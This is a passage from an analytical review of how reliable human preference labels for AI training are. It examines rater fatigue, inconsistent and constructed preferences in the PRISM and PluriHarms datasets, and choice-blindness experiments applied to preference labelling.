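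They also looked for what they call autopilot, in which a rater keeps repeating the same label without thinking. They measured it by the average length of a run of identical labels, which rose from 1.4–1.5 during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was steady for two raters and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more also became more common for the same two raters from the fifth batch onwards, while agreement fell.

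Run length is harder to interpret than it looks, because careful raters produce runs too. If the tweets come in random order, the expected run length is approximately

1 / (1 − the sum of the squared label shares).

In the final dataset, about 15% of the tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. The squares of these shares add up to 0.38, so a fully attentive rater would average runs of about 1.6 identical labels. In a batch that was 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral, the same rater would average 1.85. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest a warning whenever the average passes 1.8, so this batch would trigger one even if the rater never lost attention.

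All three raters labelled the same tweets, so a more lopsided batch should have lengthened everyone's runs by a similar amount. One rater's runs grew less, so a change in the tweets cannot fully explain the longer runs, and the other two raters must have changed how they used the labels. They may have stopped thinking, or they may have begun to call borderline negative tweets neutral, which would also produce longer runs. To tell these apart, researchers could shuffle each rater's labels within a batch and measure the runs again. Shuffling keeps the mix of labels but removes their order, so only original runs longer than the shuffled ones suggest that one label is influencing the next.

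In this project, a rule that flagged fast labels would not have found the bad batches. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but raters sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement collapsed only after their speed had levelled off. Raters also took about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. Early acceleration is often just learning. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) describes a similar drop in labelling time over roughly the first 25 tweets that a rater labels.

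### What else changed between March and May

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last rater's label on the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Raw agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

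Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the pattern to shared context. Raters who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy and a similar sense of where the boundaries lie, but these diverge when raters work weeks apart. The researchers think declining engagement causes both the longer runs and the lower agreement.

But the gap in time grew as the project went on, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. The batches also fell at different points in the university calendar. The raters labelled the first three between 14 and 28 March, during ordinary lectures, and the fifth between 10 and 18 April, when tests and assignment deadlines peaked. The seventh ran from 24 April to 24 May, as students prepared for the end of the semester. By the last batch, the raters had labelled thousands of tweets, were thinking about exams, had trained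 on the rules many weeks earlier and were working at different times from each other. Any of these could lower agreement.

Fatigue from long or repetitive work doesn't explain some of this well. The raters split the later batches into more sessions with longer breaks, which should have helped if long sittings were the problem. They may instead have grown bored with the whole project or given it less attention than their exams. A manager would respond differently to each of these problems. Shorter sessions wouldn't help a student with a test the next day. Postponing the work might, but it wouldn't relieve boredom.

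The tweets may also have become harder to label. The researchers tested this in two ways and found no sign of it. Kappa fell only from 0.77 for the shortest tweets to 0.73 for the longest, and it was the same whether or not a language detector ranked Setswana as the most likely language. Raters disagreed most often over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, with 1,448 disagreements between pairs of raters, compared with 420 over positive or neutral. The researchers attribute this to indirect and ironic comment on politics, in which a statement of fact can carry a judgement. Neither test measures this, because an ironic tweet can be short and in perfect Setswana. Unless the researchers assigned tweets to batches at random, later batches could have contained more irony.

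### Near-perfect agreement within a minute

The figure of 0.98 needs explaining as much as the figure of 0.65. The 901 tweets give 2,703 pairs of labels, and a kappa of 0.98 means that only about 43 of those pairs differ. The researchers themselves call the task's boundary ambiguous, and the same three people disagreed on 28% of pairs when they worked more than a day apart.

Kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 as soon as the gap passes one minute, then stays at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day. If a shared mood or a fresh memory of the rules produced the agreement, it should fade gradually, because raters do not lose their energy or their understanding of irony in half an hour. Only 120 tweets have gaps between one minute and an hour, so kappa is less certain in that range, but the drop is large.

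One possible explanation is that the raters were in contact. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, three people who reach the same tweet within a minute are only about three to seven tweets apart. The raters stayed that close for hundreds of tweets, which would be difficult unless they had arranged to work together. Abdulmumin and colleagues describe the labelling as independent. The software hid each rater's labels from the others, but it could not stop people in the same room or on the same call from discussing a difficult tweet. There is no direct evidence that they did.

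Easy tweets or early batches could explain part of the 0.98 figure, but kappa was 0.92 across the first batch, so an early batch alone does not seem enough to produce it. The researchers have released the time of every label, so anyone could compare tweets labelled together with tweets labelled apart within a single batch. If the gap in agreement remained, exam periods and accumulated boredom could not explain it, since both kinds of tweet would come from the same few days. The comparison would not show whether the raters talked to each other.

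The value of three labels depends on the raters working independently. Suppose each rater would label 80% of tweets correctly when choosing between negative and neutral. If they work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%, of tweets. If one rater decides and the others follow, agreement is perfect but accuracy stays at 80%. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend shared online sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets in real time, to bring kappa closer to 0.98. Such sessions could raise kappa while losing the accuracy gained from using three independent raters.

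The project also had no independent set of correct labels, so the fall in kappa does not show that accuracy fell. If the raters conferred early on and stopped when their timetables diverged, agreement would drop even though each rater judged as well as before. The later batches would then better reflect how ambiguous the tweets are. To test this, researchers could give a random sample from every batch to a new group of native speakers and see whether the early labels match their judgements better than the late labels do.

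### What a random order would settle

Much of the uncertainty arises because all three raters saw the same tweets at the same stage. If each rater had received all the tweets in a different random order, every tweet would have been equally likely to come early or late, so harder tweets could not have collected at the end. Raters would also seldom have reached the same tweet within a minute of each other, so they would have had little opportunity to confer about it.

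The design would also show what kind of change had occurred. Some tweets would get early labels from both raters, some late labels from both, and some one of each. Suppose a simplified task has two possible labels and a careful rater is right 95% of the time. Two careful raters then agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 91% of tweets. The table gives the agreement expected under three accounts of what happens later.

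| What happens late in the project | Both early | One early, one late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters stay the same | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 30% of labels become coin flips | 91% | 78% | 70% |
| All raters reverse their judgement on the same 20% of tweets | 91% | 74% | 91% |

If agreement declined in the original order but not in the random one, the cause was the tweets themselves or raters conferring. Careless clicking lowers agreement most on items that both raters labelled late. If raters all change in the same way, perhaps because they adopt the same shortcut, their late labels agree with each other as well as their early ones did, and the change shows up only when late labels are compared with early ones. Reporting agreement for each batch would therefore miss this kind of change, although it would have revealed the decline in Setswana.

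A random order cannot separate the effect of time spent on the project from the effect of the time of year, because raters who start together also reach their exams together. To separate the two, researchers would need to stagger the starting dates so that some raters were in their first week when others were in their sixth. A random order also cannot show which labels were correct, so researchers would need items with known answers for that.

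### Strain that moves many raters the same way

The case in the last row of the table concerns Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk most. They propose that long exposure to distressing material could change many raters' preferences in the same direction. This hypothesis is untested, and it is about distress more than tiredness, though a hard shift could cause both.

The standard preference formula gives each output one score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the score depend on the rater's state, s:

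P(A over B, in state s) = sigmoid(r(A, s) − r(B, s)).

The reward model is not given the raters' states, so it learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states raters were in when they chose.

Suppose a user writes about a bereavement. Output A offers warm, unconditional reassurance, while output B acknowledges the loss and soon suggests where to find help. Unstrained raters are evenly divided, so the difference in scores is 0. For strained raters the difference is 1, and they choose A 73% of the time. If a quarter of the labels come from strained raters, A wins 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 73% = 56% of comparisons. The reward model then learns a difference of about 0.23, which matches neither group. Persistent strain therefore adds error in one direction, whereas day-to-day swings in raters' state would only add random error.

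Strain from distressing material could reach preference data in two ways. Workers who review violent or abusive material for a safety project may later move to preference ranking at the same company and still be affected by it. The preference task may also itself include prompts about self-harm, abuse or crisis. In the first case, a rater's choices should depend on earlier assignments, while in the second they should drift within a session as distressing prompts accumulate.

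The central prediction is that raters will increasingly prefer unconditionally reassuring answers the longer they are exposed to distressing material. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable as exposure grew, if labels did not change over time after controlling for prompt topic, model version and changes in the instructions, or if individual raters showed no drift within their sessions. Only companies and their contractors hold the records needed for these tests. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because raters with more exposure may also receive different prompts or come from different teams. Randomly assigning raters to distressing or neutral material would give a clearer answer but would raise ethical problems.

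The other four predictions concern the trained models, which outsiders can examine:

- The reassuring style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models should spend more of a reply on reassurance, relative to practical suggestions.
- They should refuse less often when a prompt lies between a request for support and a safety risk.

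Failure on these points would count against the hypothesis, but success would be weak evidence for it, because a company may deliberately train a comforting assistant. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept this and present their proposed pilot study only as a check on the measurements. The pilot would compare three stages in the training of Tulu 3, a family of open models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied preference ratings for that training, so the pilot could detect the reassuring style but could not trace it to tired or distressed people.

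### Direct evidence on preference raters

Direct measurements of fatigue among RLHF raters are scarce. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found that most evidence of psychological strain in data work comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little from preference ranking. Even in moderation and safety work, evidence that workers suffer does not show that their labels change. Preference datasets available to researchers usually include the prompts, outputs and choices, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a rater ID. They rarely include how long raters had been working, when they last took a break or what they had read that day.

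Studies of other labelling tasks have similar gaps. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five layouts for labelling hate speech and offensive language, and found that the layout changed both the labels and the performance of models trained on them. The researchers suspected that order and fatigue also mattered but did not test either. *Who and What?* (2026), which examines why raters differ over offensive language, does not cover the effects of batches and item order, or each rater's consistency over time.

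Some researchers have designed remedies without such measurements. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, built a system that chooses a rater for each item partly by mood and fatigue. It reduced labelling errors, but the raters were simulated, and Mortágua had programmed fatigue to lower their performance by 2% or 4%. The experiment shows that taking fatigue into account can help if fatigue has the assumed effect, but not how large the effect is in people.

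Developers could measure the effect of fatigue on raters' choices without a separate study. Many comparisons can be shown to raters in any order, so a developer could randomly assign them to the beginning or end of a shift and give some of them to several raters. The developer would need to keep a code for each rater and each session's start and end times. It could then check whether raters choosing between the same pairs favour longer, more confident or more reassuring outputs more often late in a shift than early in one.

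## Raters who answer the same question differently

Raters may change their answers when they are tired at the end of a shift, but they may also do so when they are fresh. A rater with no opinion about an output still has to move the slider or click a button, and might answer differently the next day. Survey researchers and psychologists detect such answers by repeating the question or rewording it.

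### Absent opinions and opinions formed on the spot

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) analysed a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, a person's answer in one interview barely predicted their answer in the next. These answers were about as closely related over four years as over two, though they should have been less alike over the longer gap if people's opinions had been drifting.

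Suppose the correlation between people's answers to the same question two years apart is 0.3. If opinions drift steadily, the correlation over four years should be about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If instead 30% of people hold a fixed opinion, split evenly between two sides, and everyone else guesses, the correlation stays at 0.3 however long the gap. Converse showed that the second kind of model could fit the data, and he later called the guesses non-attitudes. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

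Repeating a question once cannot show which individuals are guessing, because with two possible answers, half of the guessers will give the same answer again by chance. In this example, 65% of people would give the same answer twice, though only 30% have an opinion.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem, which he called the construction of preference. People often have no ready-made ranking of the options, so they build one from the considerations that the question brings to mind. In experiments with gambles, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people would choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. A rater who constructs a preference can still give the same answer when the question is repeated exactly, because the same wording may bring the same considerations to mind. Rewording the question is more likely to reveal that the preference was constructed.

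The two ideas overlap. The political scientist John Zaller argued that people hold many conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind most readily at the time. On that account, someone whose answers change may know and care a good deal about the subject. Researchers are still studying the sources of this instability, and *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint* (Nepaul and Stern, 2026) models several of them together.

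Raters of AI outputs show something like Slovic's reversals. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students score individual answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choose between the same answers in pairs. The students' choices matched the ranking implied by their own scores only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases they chose the answer they had scored lower, and the remaining mismatches involved a tie in one format. Two different students choosing between the same pair agreed 59% of the time, about as often as students' choices matched their own scores. Some of the mismatch between students' scores and choices is probably ordinary inconsistency, but the experiment could not show how much because nobody repeated a task in the same format.

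### Finding repeats in existing data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both kinds of instability in two public datasets. The first was PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), the source of the earlier example about the South African president. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, wrote their own prompts and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at every turn. Kirk and colleagues accept that a slider makes each person's scores noisier because it demands more thought than a simple choice.

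The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings by 100 people in the United States of how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 prompts. The scale ran from 0 (for example, a question about the weather) to 100 (a question about trafficking children). A language model wrote the prompts in sets of eleven, each set covering one subject and ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and the researchers kept at most two from each set. Two prompts that look alike may therefore have been written to differ in harm.

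Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to repeat questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched both for near-repeats. They used software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and compared the lists on a measure that equals 1 for identical prompts. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM but lowered the threshold to 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one rater's two scores differed by 15 points or more.

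That threshold is fairly low. The researchers chose it because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts they saw within raters, but if such shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, about a third of them will exceed it. They recommend that future studies use a stricter threshold by measuring how much attentive raters vary on clear-cut items, then setting the threshold 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference.

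In PRISM, 136 of 683 matched pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers. In the other 71, the rater scored two different answers, nearly always to the same prompt, and may have had good reason to score them differently.

The median PRISM rater's inconsistency rate is much higher, at 56.4%, but it can't come from the same 683 pairs. Only 27% of the raters in that analysis had even one inconsistent pair, so the median would be zero. The figure probably comes from a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The 8,011 opening prompts, with up to four answers each, could alone supply as many as 48,000 pairs, so much of this pool may consist of different models' answers to the same prompt, and Kirk and colleagues asked people to give those answers different scores.

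### Forty-four identical items

For a cleaner test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent pairs with the same prompt, answer and model. This left 44 cases, with differences of 15 to 90 points, averaging 35. They sorted these into four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Cases | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference, so the score carries no information | 25 (57%) | 36.5 |
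| Constructed preference | The rater judges by whatever stands out at the time | 14 (32%) | 33.1 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the answer or misuses the scale | 4 (9%) | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater has a real view that is not fully formed | 1 (2%) | 22.0 |

One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would produce it. Another rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classed this as a constructed preference, since the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind. One rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's question, which the researchers classed as a measurement artefact.

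The 57% is a share of unstable scores, not of all scores. The analysis included only cases whose scores differed, so the result can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

The classes also depend on more than the retest, which all 44 cases failed in the same way. They differed mainly in content. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases. They classified none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks that way. They see this pattern as support for their classification. But they had used the type of content, and whether a preference about it was plausible, to assign the classes, so a strong association between content and class was likely. They acknowledge that the coding was interpretive and that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed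 preference could produce identical scores.

The greeting could belong in either class. Participants saw up to four answers to an opening prompt together, and a plain "How can I help you today?" might seem better beside a rude reply than beside a warm one. If a rater scored it by comparison with the other answers, their preference would depend on context.

Some of the 44 may not be retests. After the opening turn, participants scored two answers from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same text twice. In one published example, two identical replies that accept the user's thanks and mention the model's tips on investing money scored 100 and 50. A model is unlikely to have given such a specific reply word for word in two separate conversations, so the rater more likely saw both copies at once.

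A score of exactly 50 appears in four of the nine published examples. If the slider started in the middle, some raters may have moved it for one copy of an answer and left it alone for the other. The difference in scores would then be a problem with the task and reveal little about whether they had a preference. PRISM groups its scores by conversation and turn, so researchers could check which identical answers appeared together.

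### Seven pairs of harmful or harmless prompts

The rewording test compared each rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair, giving 673 comparisons across seven pairs of PluriHarms prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In 47 of the 281 comparisons for those three pairs (16.7%), the rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

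| Subject of the equivalent pair | Raters | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

One rater gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. The researchers attribute such gaps to constructed preferences, with raters reacting to the technical vocabulary rather than the underlying request.

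But raters also score reworded questions differently because of ordinary inconsistency. If every score carried an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, a rater's two scores for an identical prompt would differ by more than 30 points about 16% of the time. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would need some raters to score the same prompt twice, then check whether scores differ more on the reworded pairs. No rater in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice.

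The average scores for the Goldman Sachs and app prompts barely moved, so the changes in individual scores cancelled out across the group. The reactor average fell by 15 points, which random error among 91 people is very unlikely to produce. If the two reactor prompts are equivalent, this drop is directional error.

The paired prompts may not ask the same question. One reactor prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, and someone without training might think maximising output is a normal industrial aim. One app prompt specifies that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. Elsewhere in the analysis, the researchers treat a stated safe purpose as a reason to expect a lower score. One researcher made these judgements about the pairs.

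In the other four pairs, the researchers expected raters to find one prompt worse than the other. In 31 of 392 comparisons, or 7.9%, the rater scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues think such reversals are probably non-attitudes, but say unusual values could also explain them. Some of the expected orderings are debatable. In one prompt about self-injury, the user says they want to avoid the risks. The researchers expected this to lower the prompt's score, but a rater might not believe it.

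By the 15-point rule, every matched pair in PluriHarms was inconsistent, apparently because a pair counted as inconsistent if even one rater out of 100 scored the two prompts that far apart. When each rater's scores were compared separately, about 219 of the 673 comparisons (33%) differed by more than 15 points. In 106 of those, or nearly half, the prompts were not equivalent and the rater gave the higher score to the one the researchers also considered worse, as they would expect a careful rater to do.

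These counts use the definitions in the paper's appendix. The main text defines the categories differently, and its definitions can't be right for a pair of prompts about gaining children's trust online. They would mean that 80% of raters scored the prompt about younger children 16 to 30 points higher than the one about teenagers, but the average gap was only 6 points.

The researchers also ran a small survey of 15 participants with two reworded pairs. About 13% of participants, or two people, changed a score by 15 points or more. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's average shift of 17.7 points.

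### Why consistent raters scored harm higher

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined whether inconsistency changes the verdict that a group of raters reaches. They could not use repeated items for this, so they measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy. Three language models assigned prompts to themes, and the analysis covered cases where a rater had scored at least five prompts on one theme. For each rater and theme,

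inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores.

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores within a theme vary as much as a random selection of their scores. Most raters averaged below 1, and the inconsistent raters did not form a separate cluster. Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so developers could not use them to screen out inconsistent raters.

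Raters with below-median ratios scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent raters are also more permissive, so their inconsistency is not symmetrical noise. If so, treating all raters alike would bias the labels towards permissiveness.

The limits of the scale could also produce the link. Suppose one rater scores five mild prompts at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and five severe ones at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A stricter rater adds 40 points to every score but cannot go above 100. The variance of the severe scores falls from 200 to 16, only because four of the five are now 100.

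Dividing by each rater's own variance corrects for part of this. In the example, the average ratio across both themes is 0.24 for the lenient rater and 0.23 for the strict one, so they look almost equally consistent. For the severe theme alone, however, the ratios are 0.24 and 0.03, and the strict rater looks far more consistent. How well the correction works therefore depends on which themes dominate the average. Comparing only prompts near the middle of the scale would test the explanation directly.

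A more basic problem is that Li and colleagues selected the prompts within a theme to cover a range of harm, so a careful rater should give them different scores. A rater who treats every mention of self-harm as dangerous, including a request for safety information, would have a low ratio and a high average. The measure would count that rater as consistent, though they may have reacted to the subject without considering the request.

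To see whether the difference could change decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm score exceeded 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But according to the appendix, compared with using everyone, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent ones did. The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

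Some verdicts would flip no matter which raters were removed. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the three middle levels of harm, where raters are often divided. If 55% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, five chosen at random will reach the opposite verdict 41% of the time. Repeated draws reduce this effect. To find out how many flips come from inconsistency, though, the researchers would also have to remove the same number of raters at random and compare the results.

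A changed verdict is not necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering improves a reward model. If the inconsistent raters mostly add random error, the experiments with randomly replaced labels suggest removing them would bring only a modest gain. If they hold more permissive views, removing them would take those views out of the data.

### Inattention and richer noise models

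Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness doesn't explain all of these results. They note that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that those who remained could tell harmless prompts from dangerous ones. They also argue that carelessness should affect clear prompts as much as reworded ones. They make a similar point about PRISM, where the kind of instability varied with the content.

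This makes it unlikely that the raters were careless throughout, but it doesn't rule out brief lapses. The study included two catch items in a questionnaire that people completed before scoring any prompts. A person could pass both and still misread one prompt out of 150 an hour later, and a single slip can produce a swing from 100 to 0. Clear prompts also tend to produce smaller differences when attention is steady, because most people place them near an end of the scale. The PRISM argument is weaker still, because the researchers used the content to decide what kind of instability each case showed.

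Another objection is that developers already expect noisy labels and could extend their noise models to cover these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic, but they point out that reactions to wording follow surface features of the text, so a better model would have to represent those features explicitly. It would also need data from repeated or reworded items, which developers have to pay for.

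A third argument is that models trained on human preferences work well, so the labels must be good enough. The researchers suggest that the flaws may be harmless in everyday use, or that models may learn the valid patterns despite them. The evaluations may also share the training data's flaws, in which case a good score would be weak evidence that the labels are good enough.

### Consistent answers to a different question

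A rater can pass every retest and rewording check while judging outputs by a standard the developer did not intend. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical enough to act on. Each could apply their own meaning consistently for months. When their ratings differ, they appear to want different things from an AI model, though they might rank the outputs identically if they agreed on what the word meant.

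Groups of raters may answer the same question differently because they interpret it differently, a problem psychologists call measurement non-invariance. It requires a different response from a real conflict of values. A developer who confuses the two might build separate reward models for groups that only needed clearer instructions, or rewrite the instructions until a real disagreement disappeared.

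Definitions help only partly, because people also interpret the words in them differently. Asking separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written may work better. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage a range of views. They concluded that scoring and choosing may measure different aspects of quality, or different things altogether.

To detect different interpretations, researchers can look for items that two groups score differently even though their scores match on other items meant to measure the same quality. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. It shows where interpretations may differ but not what they are, so Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the criteria and reached their judgements. Such interviews rely on raters knowing why they chose as they did,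 but people sometimes give reasons for a choice they never made.

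## Raters who defend a choice they did not make

Psychologists have used a card trick to test how well people know the reasons for their own choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked why they had chosen it. For three pairs, the experimenter used hidden duplicate cards to hand over the rejected face instead.

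People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. The researchers called this choice blindness. People detected swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones, though they did better when they had unlimited time to choose. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

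The explanations for swapped choices were as long, detailed, emotional and certain as those for real ones. Some people cited a feature that only the face they were handed had, which cannot have been their reason for choosing the other face. Others described the face they had actually picked. One person, holding a photograph of a solemn-looking woman, claimed to have chosen her for her smile.

### Four swaps in twenty comparisons

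Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the trick to preference labelling. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, each read 20 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, shown with two AI answers side by side, and selected the better answer. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. On four of these pages, it was the answer they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and did not show the other answer, so participants could recognise the swap only from memory.

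Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. Two language models coded the written reasons, and a swap counted as reported only if the participant explicitly said that the displayed answer was not the one they had selected. A participant who only criticised the displayed answer counted as not having noticed the swap.

Wu also used language models to work out which answer each reason drew on.

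| What the participant wrote about | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer shown on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant compared two answers to the question of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". They chose the one that traced the name to Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. That answer does not explain the name, and it wrongly includes the sun among objects in the night sky. The participant still praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited the line about brightness.

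Only about a fifth of the swaps produced a reason of this kind. More often, participants described the answer they had chosen, even though the screen showed the other one. Wu interprets this as implicit memory, but some participants may have had a reason ready and typed it without rereading the page. In either case, they remembered something specific about their choice. The generic reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", fit any answer, so they reveal little about what the participant remembered.

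### What the 91% figure measures

The software recorded each choice before the justification page appeared, and the swap changed only that page. A developer training on these data would have received the participants' actual choices in all 200 cases. The result therefore does not mean that 91% of preference labels are false. It also does not show that labels are unstable, because participants never compared the same pair twice. In a separate experiment, Wu deliberately reversed training labels, but that measures how wrong labels affect a reward model, not how common they are.

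Wu argues that participants who notice a swap but stay silent produce "the same corrupted training signal" as those who miss it. That would be true only if the swap had changed the label. The experiment is more relevant to interfaces that ask raters to confirm a recorded choice. If a rater clicks the wrong button, or a software fault reverses two answers, a confirmation page like Wu's could leave most of these errors uncorrected. Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen, which should make errors easier to spot.

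Many participants may also have had only a weak preference. Their choices matched the dataset's original labels 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Differences in taste could explain some of the disagreement, but so could pairs of nearly equal quality, where people would have little reason to remember which answer they picked. Participants did not rate how strongly they preferred their choice, so Wu could not check whether strong preferences were harder to swap unnoticed.

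Political surveys suggest that people are more likely to correct an altered answer when they hold the original view strongly. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, moved some of the participants' answers to the other side of an agreement scale and asked whether they wanted to change them. Overall, participants left 55% of the altered answers uncorrected. They corrected about a quarter when their original view was weak, and the rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for the strongest views. But the software moved every altered answer to a point just past the middle of the scale, so stronger answers moved further and the change was easier to see.

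### Noticing without objecting

Participants may also notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first of two experiments, 41 people chose between colour photographs in 30 trials. In eight of the trials, the photograph they had rejected then appeared for five seconds before they explained their choice.

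Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers later revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all the photographs. They identified 84% of the swaps, including about five in six of those they had not reported, and seldom picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils also widened on unreported swaps, with no detectable difference from reported ones.

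Many of those who reported only some of the swaps said they had first thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error. Nine of the ten people who reported none thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Online raters may have another reason to stay silent. Wu admitted only people whose previous work had an approval rate of at least 95%, and someone protecting that rate may hesitate to tell a client that the task is broken.

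Grassi and colleagues estimate that, across both experiments, people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report. People later identified 83% of their unreported swaps in the first experiment but only 29% in the second, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of faces. The overall estimate therefore cannot be applied to AI answers, which may be more or less memorable than the items in either experiment. People may also have guessed some swaps correctly once they knew about the trick.

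The pupil evidence is disputed too. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) cited early data in which people's pupils did not widen at swaps they failed to report. According to Grassi and colleagues, a 2023 paper by several of the same researchers found widening but attributed it to mental effort. Rieznik and colleagues found a similar partial signal in their survey. When people left an altered answer uncorrected, their average confidence in it was 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers at similar points on the scale. They may have partly noticed the change, or felt less sure of a position that wasn't theirs.

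The number of people who appear to notice also depends on how researchers ask. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) had 32 people in Singapore choose between faces on a computer and type their reasons. Each person saw five swaps. Twelve people reported a swap during the task, and another twelve did when a questionnaire asked about problems. When the researchers explained that some participants had seen swapped faces and others had not, 26 said they were in the swapped group, though some may have guessed. In Wu's experiment, 11 of the 50 participants reported a swap during the task, and 20 had shown some awareness by the end of a follow-up questionnaire.

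These results make it hard to say how many of Wu's participants really failed to notice the swaps. The reason they said nothing matters to a developer, because a rater who remembers the original choice but assumes a computer error may have had a clear preference, while one who can't remember it may have had a weak preference, or may have had a good reason and forgotten it.

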